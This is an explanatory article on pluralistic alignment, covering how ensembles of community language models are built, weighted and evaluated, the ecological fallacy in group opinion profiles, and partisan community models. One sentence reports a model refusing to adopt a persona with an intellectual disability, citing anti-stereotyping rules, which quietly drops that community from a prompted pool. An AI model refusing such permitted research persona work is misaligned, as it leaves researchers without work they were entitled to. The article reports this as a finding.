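# How finely to divide communities in pluralistic language model ensembles

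## How an ensemble of community models works

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one token (a small piece of a word) at a time. After a model's initial training, developers usually adjust it to give answers that human raters prefer. This adjustment merges everyone's ratings, so the model drifts towards an averaged preference. Averaging does little harm on factual questions, such as the boiling point of water, but on euthanasia or immigration, where people disagree because of politics, faith or upbringing, an averaged answer may match hardly anyone's view.

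One method in the research field of pluralistic alignment uses an ensemble. A large general model answers a contested question using responses from several smaller language models, each of which represents the views of one named community. These smaller models are called community models, and the set that a system uses is its pool. Someone has to choose the communities, which could be political parties, nations, religions, subcultures, or a combination as narrow as older Black Republican women. Granularity is how finely that choice divides the population.

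### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism that people may want from a system. In Overton pluralism, the response contains every reasonable answer, meaning any answer that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a significant part of the population agrees with. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In steerable pluralism, the system can adopt a perspective on request and stay faithful to it. In distributional pluralism, the system gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

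These aims can conflict. A complete Overton answer may present a view held by 5% of people beside one held by 60% without showing which is more common, and Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance for this reason. A distributional system would give the rarer view 5% of the time. However, it would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and someone must first choose which population it should represent, which is awkward for a chatbot used worldwide. Steering depends most directly on how finely communities are divided, because an answer for too broad a group hides the differences within it.

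### From a community's texts to an answer

The original design, from *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), starts with a corpus, or body of text, for each community. Its default pool reuses six corpora assembled for a study of political bias, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). Three come from news outlets and three from Reddit, with a left, centre and right corpus for each source. The researchers labelled the news articles using AllSides, a website that rates the leanings of media outlets. They took the left and right Reddit posts from existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits (the site's forums), and used a classifier to filter out posts that looked hateful. For the Reddit centre, they used subreddits that are not about politics. One of the six "communities" therefore consists of people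 discussing topics other than politics, and three consist of journalists' writing, which differs somewhat from the opinions of the people who read it.

The next step is fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new text. Each community model starts as a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is then trained to predict the next token in its community's corpus. A technique called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on learns the opinions in the texts, along with their tone and common subjects, without anyone writing down what the community believes.

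When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment of at most 512 tokens. On the topic of taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board, one model's comment focused on the owners' right to remove content, another's on free speech, and another's on the risk that users would move somewhere more hidden. Several of the comments weigh both sides in a measured tone unlike that of a partisan forum. Training was a single light pass over the corpus, which seems to have left much of the starting model intact.

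The main model then reads the comments and writes an answer. The design uses only the main model's output text and token probabilities, so the builder can use a commercial model without access to its parameters. The main model also adds material to the comments. For example, it answered a question about putting an injured animal out of its misery with an argument about every creature's right to live that it didn't credit to any community.

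The design is modular because a community can be added by training one more small model, but each added model increases computing time. *Modular Pluralism* estimates that six community models add about 10% to the computing time of a main model with 405 billion parameters. At that rate, a hundred narrow communities would take more computing time than the main model itself. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover several views in one answer.

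### One question, combined three ways

Suppose, in an example with invented comments and numbers, that the question is whether the law should let doctors help patients end their lives. The options are "yes, for any adult who suffers unbearably", "only for the terminally ill" and "never". The pool has one model each for Democrats, independents and Republicans, and each model generates a comment. The Democratic comment focuses on control over one's own death. In the independent comment, the practice is acceptable near the end of life if two doctors agree. The Republican comment is about the sanctity of life and old people who feel they are a burden.

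For an Overton answer, the system gives the main model the question and all three comments, and the main model summarises the comments. The user gets a paragraph with the case for control, the case for safeguards and the case against, but no percentages. The paragraph will leave out the view of a libertarian Republican who favours the widest option, unless a comment or the main model happens to raise it.

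For a steerable answer, the user requests a particular view, such as that of a conservative Catholic. The system prompts the main model to pick the comment that best reflects that description, and the main model writes its answer from that comment. Because the pool has no Catholic model, the main model would probably pick the Republican comment, and the user would get Republican rather than Catholic reasoning.

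For a distributional answer, the main model takes the question three times, each time with a different comment in front of it. The system records how much probability the main model gives to each option. It then averages the three distributions:

$$d = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

In this formula $d_i$ is the distribution for community $i$, $w_i$ is that community's weight, and the weights sum to one.

| | Share of population | Any suffering adult | Terminally ill only | Never |
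|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Independents | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Republicans | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average, equal weights | | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Average, weights by share | | 42% | 33% | 25% |

For instance, the "never" figure in the last row is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 25. *Modular Pluralism* keeps the weights equal by default but allows them to follow population share, with party registration as its example.

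The first three rows show probabilities from the main model, not counts of people. For example, the 10% for Democrats who answer "never" is the probability that the model still gives to "never" after reading one Democratic comment. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this design because each community contributes a single distribution, which leaves variation among its members implicit.

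### Communities from texts and communities from labels

A builder can also skip the training and use persona prompting, which means instructing an ordinary model to answer as, say, a Catholic or a Republican. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) kept the three ways of combining comments but replaced the trained pool with personas that a model generates for each question. One is a "Public Health Steward" with a utilitarian ethic and a duty to reduce harm to the population. This method adapts the pool to each topic without any training. But a census doesn't count people by such personas, so it is unclear what a population weight for one could mean. Wu and colleagues instead base their prompts on groups that public statistics describe, by age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity.

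The two kinds of community model fail in different ways. A trained one depends on who wrote its texts. In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) trained eleven add-ons for groups such as Germans, conservatives and teenagers, using subreddits where anyone may ask a question but only members of the group should answer. When asked about gun laws, their model for women replied as an Australian. They conclude that the women who post in one forum do not represent women in general, and that each also writes as someone of a certain age, country and politics, so the training data for "women" reflects those traits too.

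A community model may also have nothing to offer on a subject its training texts don't cover. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the models from *Modular Pluralism* on health questions and found viewpoints missing from their comments. The ensemble mostly advised the reader to consult professionals when asked about donating one's only kidney. The same main model, when simply instructed to be pluralistic, brought up cultural and religious beliefs.

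A prompted community has no texts of its own and relies on what the general model already associates with its label. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned and prompted communities with the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The fine-tuned models often overstated disagreement within a group. The prompted ones often collapsed a group onto one stereotyped answer. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning reshapes a model with many members' words, while a label is a strong signal that narrows the range of answers. This is plausible, but the study used one small base model, and the contrast did not hold for liberals and conservatives, for whom both methods produced less spread than real respondents show.

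Using a larger model does not prevent the narrowing. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that a model with 70 billion parameters could usually identify a group's majority opinion, but put almost all its probability on a single option. Prompts can also fail outright. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that one model refused to take on a persona with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. A pool built from prompts can lose a community this way without anyone deciding to exclude it.

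In practice, dividing communities finely is easier with prompting than with training. Anyone can write a prompt for older Black Republican women in a few seconds, but a corpus of their writing large enough to train on may not exist.

### Dividing the same people

A 68-year-old Black woman in Georgia might vote Republican, attend a Baptist church and spend her evenings on a gardening forum. Every division places her in a community, but which community represents her depends on the division. The last row of the table uses a cell, which is a group defined by one value for each of several attributes.

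| Division | Her community | Can a person be in two groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Republicans | No, if registration or a single survey answer decides; yes, if it depends on what people read |
| Nation | Americans | No, by country of residence; dual citizens and emigrants blur the line |
| Religion | Baptists, or Protestants, or Christians | Rarely, if a survey form allows one answer; yes, if the pool mixes broad and narrow labels |
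| Subculture | Gardeners on her forum | Yes, and most people are in several |
| Cell | Black Republican women over 65 | No, provided each attribute in it is exclusive |

Overlap between communities can distort the average, though it matters little for summarising or selecting comments, where the worst result is some repetition. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that the formula recovers a population's opinion only if every person falls into exactly one group. Imagine a town of 100 adults in which 90 attend church, 60 use a support forum for chronic illness and 50 do both. Half the town would permit assisted dying: 44 of the churchgoers and 46 of the forum users, with 40 people in both counts. Weighting the two groups by size gives (44 + 46) / 150, or 60%, instead of the true 50%. The average is too high because it counts the 50 people in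 both groups twice, and 80% of them would permit assisted dying.

By this standard, the default pool of *Modular Pluralism* does not divide the public into separate groups, since the same person can read right-leaning news and post in a right-leaning subreddit. The pool's average may still be a useful blend of perspectives, but it does not estimate how many people hold each view.

Builders can sort people into groups that don't overlap, but each method has a drawback. Haller and colleagues deleted comments by users who had posted in related forums, for example both the liberal and the conservative one, which removes the people who take part in more than one community. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) covered 112 subreddits and kept only users active in at least two. It assigned each user to the subreddit where that user was most active, which ignores their other memberships.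 Making a separate group for each combination of memberships (churchgoers who use the forum, churchgoers who do not, and so on) keeps every person and membership, but creates more groups with fewer people in each.

Even a clean division can distort the result if the weights are equal. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective in two increases its influence. In the assisted-dying example, the Republican model could be replaced with one for evangelical Republicans and one for other Republicans. If both produce the same distribution as the original and all four models have equal weights, "never" rises from 30% to 37.5% and overtakes "any suffering adult", which falls from 40% to 35%. Weighting by population share prevents this because the two new groups split the old group's 20%.

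### Measuring the distance from real opinion

Suppose the equal-weight average predicted a split of 40%, 30% and 30%, and a survey finds that the real split is 50%, 30% and 20%. Two measures of the error are common, and both are zero when the distributions are identical.

Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted distribution $P$ and the real one $Q$, and halves the sum:

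$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

That gives (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the probability sits on the wrong answer.

Jensen-Shannon distance takes a detour through the midpoint $M$ of the two distributions, here 45%, 30% and 25%:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}}$$

The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, about 0.011 here, and the distance is its square root, about 0.11. Readers can mistake one for the other because authors do not always keep the names distinct; Zhong and colleagues use both names in the same article. Both values also depend on the base of the logarithm.

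The measures differ most when a rare answer disappears from the prediction. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% while the system predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Total variation distance is again 0.10, even though the system gives no probability to an answer held by one person in ten. Jensen-Shannon distance rises to about 0.24. Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, so both penalize mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" as much as mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

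Both also describe only the level at which they are computed. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A, and a system swaps its predictions for the two groups. Its prediction for the whole population is 50–50, which is correct, so the distance is zero. Within each group, the total variation distance is 0.6.

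## The ecological fallacy and the single opinion profile

An opinion profile is the answer, or distribution of answers, that a system attributes to a group. Builders usually derive it from averages, such as the majority view in a community's texts or in a survey of its members. The system then uses the profile to represent the members' views, and sometimes to predict what a particular user thinks. Even if the average is accurate, that prediction can be wrong. Social scientists call the mistake of inferring an individual's views from group data the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" refers to data about areas and their populations.

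### Robinson's census correlations

The standard demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over to measure how strongly illiteracy correlated with being Black and with being foreign-born. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two traits have no linear relation. Robinson computed each correlation across individuals, across the 48 states and across the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions. For states and divisions, the correlation is between percentages, such as the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate.

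| Illiteracy and... | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with 3% of white Americans. The correlation between race and illiteracy is weak across individuals because most people in both groups could read, but it is almost perfect across the nine divisions.

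The second row changes sign. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the country, yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data. The corrected figure for states is −0.46, still negative.) The reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Two invented states of equal size show how this works:

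| | Foreign-born share | Illiteracy, foreign-born | Illiteracy, native-born | Illiteracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% | 8% | 1% | 3.1% |
| State B | 2% | 12% | 8% | 8.1% |

Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in both states. But someone who saw only the first and last columns would conclude the opposite.

Robinson explains that the two kinds of correlation use different numbers. New England had 6,702,000 people in the data, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. A correlation between areas uses only these totals. The correlation across individuals also requires the number of people who were both Black and illiterate, which was 4,000. Based on the totals alone, that number could be anything from zero to 76,000, so the illiteracy rate among Black New Englanders could be anything from 0% to 100%, although it was actually about 5%.

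Robinson also gives the exact relation between the correlations, which can be written as

$$r_e = \frac{r - r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

Here $r_e$ is the correlation between areas, $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, and $r_w$ is the average correlation inside the areas. The two $\eta$ terms measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 if all areas are alike to 1 if everyone within an area is the same. When traits cluster weakly, the formula divides a small difference by a very small number, so the result can be large and of either sign. For example, if both $\eta$ terms are 0.2 and the average correlation inside the areas is 0.144, a correlation of 0.118 across individuals becomes about −0.5 between areas.

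Merging states into divisions weakens the clustering further, which is why both of Robinson's correlations are stronger for the nine divisions than for the states. Similarly, when a builder compares communities in a pool, two opinions should usually look more closely linked across a few broad groups than across many narrow ones, and the link among individuals will usually be weaker still.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) reviews the history of the many statistical methods that researchers have developed since 1950 to estimate individual behaviour from aggregate data. These methods have to make assumptions about the missing overlap. Surveys measure the overlap directly, but their respondents may not be representative.

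Data on individuals can mislead as well. When Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalysed the same census with a model that also accounted for each person's state, the links between illiteracy and race or birthplace became considerably weaker. Jim Crow laws, which segregated schools, had a strong effect on illiteracy, most of all for Black residents. Subramanian and colleagues call ignoring such context the individualistic fallacy. In a pool, a label such as "Black Americans" may therefore predict an answer partly because of where its members live, in which case one national profile would fit some of them much worse than others.

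### Two errors under one name

Robinson's examples show the strict form of the fallacy, which concerns a relationship between two traits. Andrew Gelman and colleagues describe a political case in *Red State, Blue State, Rich State, Poor State*. In the 2004 presidential election, George W. Bush won the fifteen poorest states and John Kerry won nine of the eleven richest. Individual voters showed the opposite pattern, with 62% of those with incomes over $200,000 choosing Bush, against 36% of those with $15,000 or less. A builder who wanted a community model of wealthy Americans, and trained it on local news from wealthy states, could easily get one that leans Democratic even though most wealthy voters chose Bush.

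Another, looser error is to read a group's average as the view of each member. *Appendix F*, a supplement to an online textbook, counts this as an ecological fallacy too and gives the example of concluding that Sally likes *Star Wars* because most people do. The textbook calls this error easy to spot, which is true of the Sally example, but it is harder to spot in a system that stores one answer per community.

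Better data corrects the strict error but not the looser one. The 62% figure comes from data about individual voters, so it involves no inference from states. But someone who uses it to assume that a particular rich voter chose Bush will still be wrong 38% of the time.

### How much disagreement follows group lines

How wrong a single profile is depends on how much members of the group disagree with one another. Statisticians measure this by splitting the variance of opinion into two parts. Score each person 1 for supporting a policy and 0 for not supporting it. If a share $p$ of the population supports it, and group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population with support $p_g$, then

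$$p(1-p) = \sum_g w_g (p_g - p)^2 + \sum_g w_g\, p_g(1-p_g)$$

The left side is the total variance. The first sum on the right is between-group variation, which comes from differences between the group averages. The second is within-group variation, which comes from disagreement among members of the same group.

If two groups of equal size support a policy at 60% and 40%, overall support is 50% and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The within-group variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the total variance, and the other 96% is within the groups.

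Two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time if they belong to the same group and 52% of the time if they belong to different groups. The table gives the corresponding rates for other pairs of equal-sized groups.

| Support in the two groups | Variance explained by membership | Two people from the same group disagree | Two people from different groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
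| 60% and 40% | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 32% | 68% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 18% | 82% |

The share of variance explained is the square of the gap between the two groups, so it stays small until the gap is very wide. Even with support at 80% in one group and 20% in the other, which most people would call polarised, nearly two thirds of the variance is within groups.

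A difference between groups can be important even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. Robinson's correlation of 0.203 between race and illiteracy also amounts to about 4% of the variance (0.203 squared), although Black Americans were six times as likely as white Americans to be illiterate. A gap of 20 points between two groups would decide most elections. But when the share is only 4%, the group label is a poor guide to any one member's answer.

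Dividing the population more finely either moves variance from within groups to between groups or leaves the split unchanged. If every person is a separate group, no within-group variance remains. In a finite sample, the between-group share also rises when the new divisions are meaningless, because small groups differ by chance, so a rise alone is not a reason to keep dividing.

### A member who holds every majority view

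The error grows when a profile covers several issues. Suppose 60% of a group favours gun control, 60% favours higher taxes and 60% favours more immigration, and that these opinions are statistically independent. A profile made from the majority answers favours all three, but only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of members do.

| Issues on which a member holds the majority view | Share of the group |
|---|---|
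| All three | 21.6% |
| Two | 43.2% |
| One | 28.8% |
| None | 6.4% |

The composite is still the most common combination, since each of the three ways of dissenting on exactly one issue describes only 14.4% of members. But almost four in five members would disagree with at least one of its positions. With ten such issues, only 0.6% would agree with all of them.

Independence is an assumption that the three percentages cannot confirm. The share of members who hold all three views could be anywhere from zero, if the dissenters are spread out as widely as possible, to 60%, if the same people form the majority every time. As in Robinson's New England, the totals don't determine the overlap, and measuring it requires data that link each person's answers to one another.

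Political scientists have found that ordinary people's opinions are often loosely linked. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, and found much less of it in the general public than among candidates for Congress. David Broockman, in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), pointed out that a person may score as a moderate on the usual left-to-right scales without holding any moderate opinions, because their firmly liberal views on some issues and firmly conservative views on others average out to the middle.

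A community model that gives the majority answer to every question will sound more like a political candidate than like most of the people it represents. A model trained on text may also have this fault, because people who write a lot about politics probably have more constrained opinions than people who don't.

### A correct total from wrong parts

The inference also fails in the other direction, from the whole population to its groups. In the example that ended the previous section, a system swaps its predictions for groups with 80% and 20% support, but the total is still right because the two errors cancel. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim to have found it in a real system.

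The swap is one of infinitely many errors that a check of overall support would miss. With two equal groups and overall support of 50%, any two predictions that add up to 100% match the overall figure, including 50% for both groups, which erases the difference between them. Comparing the variance doesn't always expose the error either. In the swapped system, group membership explains 36% of the variance, as it does in reality, and two members of the same group disagree just as often as real members do. The error shows up only when each group's prediction is compared with that group's own answers.

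A good distributional score is therefore no evidence that the same pool can be steered. A user who asks the swapped system for the first group's perspective will get the second group's.

### Evidence from people who rate texts

Researchers can test whether group labels help to predict individuals, and the closest experiments use annotators, people who rate texts for qualities such as offensiveness. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 5,002 Americans' 111,780 ratings of whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline processed the comments with a small language model, RoBERTa, and had a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added a shared layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third kept the group layers but assigned people to groups at random.

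Real groups, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time, gave no significant improvement over the baseline or random groups. For women, for example, the baseline scored 62.23 out of 100 on a measure of predictive accuracy, the version with real groups scored 62.25 and the version with random groups scored 62.41.

The experiment tested only what a group label adds to a person's history, because every version had already learned from each annotator's own ratings. A system without that history might gain more from group labels. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that groups can supply useful base rates, and they suggest that single attributes may be too coarse. They also expect group layers to help more when the comments are about those groups.

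Their follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), addressed several of these points with a much larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. They fine-tuned it on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received the text alone, with the annotator's age, gender, race and education together, with a number identifying the annotator, or with both.

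The four attributes improved predictions on new texts when the model had already seen the annotators. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number made no real difference. For annotators the model had never seen, the attributes gave almost no benefit over the text alone.

The researchers found the explanation by separating annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high-school education or less. The attributes mainly helped with annotators who, like him, had a unique combination. Because his attributes identified him alone, the model had learned how one person rates texts rather than how a group does.

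A pool divided into narrow communities can seem accurate because each community contains only one or two people and the test includes those same people. The test has to use members who were not in the training data.

Both studies cover only reactions to short texts by annotators in the United States, and neither tested party or religion, which should matter more on a question like abortion. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic attributes improved predictions and annotators' identifying numbers made them worse.

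### Giving each group a distribution

A group's profile can record a distribution of views instead of a single one. If 60% of a group supports a policy, the profile can record 60% support and 40% opposition. This keeps the variation within the group on that question, and if the groups don't overlap and are weighted by size, their average exactly matches the population's split. A distribution is the right answer when someone asks how a group or a country divides on a single question.

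It also preserves differences that an average would hide. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale.

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups have the same mean rating, although the men cluster near the middle and the women range from one end of the scale to the other. Four raters per group are far too few to say anything about men and women in general, but they are enough to show what a mean leaves out. To compare such distributions, Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation and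 Jensen-Shannon distance, it is smaller for an error of one step than for an error of several. The distance between the men's and women's ratings averages one step per person.

It is difficult to get a model to produce the right distribution. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five options, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt, and compared both sets of probabilities with the ratings of real annotators from that group. On the Reddit comment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" when told to answer as a woman, while two of the four women chose that option.

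The effect of a profile depended on the model's training. For base models, which have not been further trained to give answers that people prefer, a profile brought predictions closer to every gender, race and education group. For instruction-tuned models, the kind that people normally chat with, the average effect was close to zero, but predictions improved for white annotators and men and worsened for Black and Asian annotators and women. Asking one of these models to answer as a Black annotator usually made it a worse match for Black annotators than giving it no profile, most clearly on offensiveness, where the models exaggerated the group's real difference. Without a profile, the models still favoured some groups, generally matching white and college-educated annotators best.

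Some of the gains had little to do with the groups. Profiles improved the match on politeness, but only 5 of the 11 shifted the models' ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average. The models had been rating emails as less polite than people did, so almost any increase in their ratings improved the match.

These results show that a builder cannot get a reliable distribution of a group's opinions by naming the group in a prompt. Distributions can still be useful, but the builder needs answers from real members. Those answers are a sample, so the distribution has a margin of error that grows as the group shrinks.

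### When each community writes one comment

An ensemble can lose a community's distribution of opinion even when that distribution was accurate to begin with. In *Modular Pluralism*, the main model receives only one comment for each community. Suppose the comments for the two earlier groups, with 60% and 40% support, each argue for the group's majority view. After reading a comment, the main model might give 90% of its probability to the view it argues for. The prediction for the whole population would still be correct at 50%, but the model would predict 90% support in one group and 10% in the other. Group membership would then appear to explain 64% of the variance instead of 4%.

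The outcome is worse if the groups lean the same way. Suppose a pool has three communities and 60% of each supports the policy. All three comments argue for the policy, so a summary of them contains no argument against it, although 40% of the population opposes it. Adding a fourth community with the same 60% majority would not help.

Comments that weigh both sides, as several in *Modular Pluralism* do, reduce this problem. They include the minority's arguments but usually omit how large the minority is. A builder could instead put survey percentages in the comment, or have each community model write several comments in proportion to its members' real views. Some newer systems generate several perspectives per group. The proportions still have to come from data on people, because a model can produce five different opinions without any of them being common in the group.

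### When the profile meets one user

A distribution is also of limited use when the system has to choose an answer for one person. It describes the group more faithfully than the majority view does, but sampling from it gives a worse guess about a member. Suppose 60% of a user's group supports a policy, and the system knows nothing else about the user. The system will be right 60% of the time if it assumes the majority view, but only 52% of the time if it picks a view at random in proportion to the distribution (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). On three independent issues with the same split, the majority profile matches the user on all three 21.6% of the time, and the random choice does so 14% of the time.

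The right answer depends on what the user has asked for. Someone who wants to know how Catholics see assisted dying is asking about a group, and a good answer would include the views of Catholics who disagree with their church. A Catholic who asks for help in thinking about a dying parent is not asking for the average Catholic's opinion. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish personalisation, which has to suit one individual, from pluralism, which concerns how a system represents many people; a system that succeeds at one may still fail at the other.

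A group profile can still serve as a first guess if the system gives it little weight and drops it when the user says something different. The annotator studies suggest that a person's own earlier answers soon become more informative than their demographic attributes. If there are no earlier answers, the system can ask the user directly.

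## Dividing by political party and ideology

Builders often start with political parties as their communities because politicians produce a lot of public text and their party membership is public. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) uses 34,174 speeches from the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, and 535,200 tweets by 597 of its members. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the U.S. Congress.

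Many parties also publish their positions in a form that a program can read directly, which a community such as gardeners does not. Before German elections, an official voter guide called Wahl-O-Mat lists 30 to 40 propositions, and the parties answer "agree", "disagree" or "neither". *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in German public administration, uses 4,788 such positions from 64 parties across four federal elections.

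Voter registers and election results supply weights, but the weights can change considerably depending on how party supporters are counted. In Gallup's polls for 2024, 43% of American adults called themselves independents and 28% named each major party. When Gallup asked the independents which party they leaned towards, most picked one, leaving about 9% of adults who leaned towards neither. A pool of Democrats, independents and Republicans could give its independent model either the largest weight or a very small one, depending on whether it counts these leaners as independents.

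### Early models of partisans

Feng and colleagues built six corpora to test whether partisan text changes a model's politics, and these later became the default pool of *Modular Pluralism*. Each Reddit corpus had roughly 800,000 to 950,000 short posts. The researchers continued training two small models of the time, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus, and then gave them the political compass test. Its 62 statements place a respondent on economic and social scales, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, a large shift towards liberal views. Most other shifts were small.

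The type of text mattered as well as its leaning. Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, while news articles moved it by only 0.64. Feng and colleagues also split the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. A pool of partisan models therefore goes out of date as the parties change.

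*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) compared partisan models with voters' survey answers. The researchers started with about a million active American Twitter users. Anyone who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones counted as a Democrat. The threshold for Republicans was two, because the site had far fewer of them. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each party's tweets, 4.7 million per party. To find out what a community thought of Joe Biden, for example, they had its model complete the phrase "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times and averaged the sentiment of the completions.

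The comparison data came from an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 adults rated 30 public figures and social groups from 0 to 100. The models predicted which party's supporters gave the higher rating with 97% accuracy. However, always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%, and averaging the sentiment of real tweets that contained the name scored 93% without any community model. The test also did not measure the size of the difference between parties or any disagreement within a party. The Republican model did show some internal disagreement, as its three most likely words after "Dr. Fauci is a" were "liar", "joke" and "hero".

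### Systems with many parties

The Swiss voting advice website smartvote matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to the same policy questions. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained a single model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, on about 100,000 comments that candidates for the national parliament had written there to explain their answers. The prompt includes a party's name. Each training example paired a comment from that party with another party's comment on the same question, and the training made the first more likely and the second less likely.

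The researchers tested the model on questions that were new in 2023. Its answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did. An annotator with a political science degree preferred its answers in about 60% of comparisons with other models. They tended to win when the annotator's reason was accuracy, but were slightly more likely to lose when it was nuance.

The improvement is clearest when another model summarises the parties' answers. On whether the state should do more for equal opportunity in education, ChatGPT produced nearly the same favourable answer for every party, including the right-wing SVP. GPT-4o summarised those answers as a broad consensus, but it summarised the trained model's answers as a disagreement, with some parties wanting more state involvement, others preferring to leave schools to the cantons, and others satisfied with existing opportunities.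 Both commercial models are now old, and newer ones may represent Swiss parties more accurately. The training method could also make parties look further apart than they are, because it penalises the other party's comment even when the two comments make much the same point.

Training a model on more speeches does not always make it better at matching a political group's positions. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, collected 87,221 speeches from the European Parliament, where national parties sit in larger groups. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model for each of five groups and compared its answers to 22 policy statements with the parties' official positions. The models for the Greens (6,398 speeches) and the far-right Identity and Democracy group (6,970) matched those positions well. The model for the centre-right European People's Party clearly did not, although it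 had the most speeches (25,455).

Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that the EPP and the Social Democrats are "big tent" groups whose members share broad goals rather than one ideology. When they tried to predict positions themselves from the parties' written justifications, they were right 90% of the time for the German Greens but 75% for the CDU, a German member of the EPP, so the difficulty wasn't limited to the model. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result in Switzerland, where a model's estimates of politicians' ideology were furthest from their voting records for the Social Democrats and captured the diversity within that party less well than in others.

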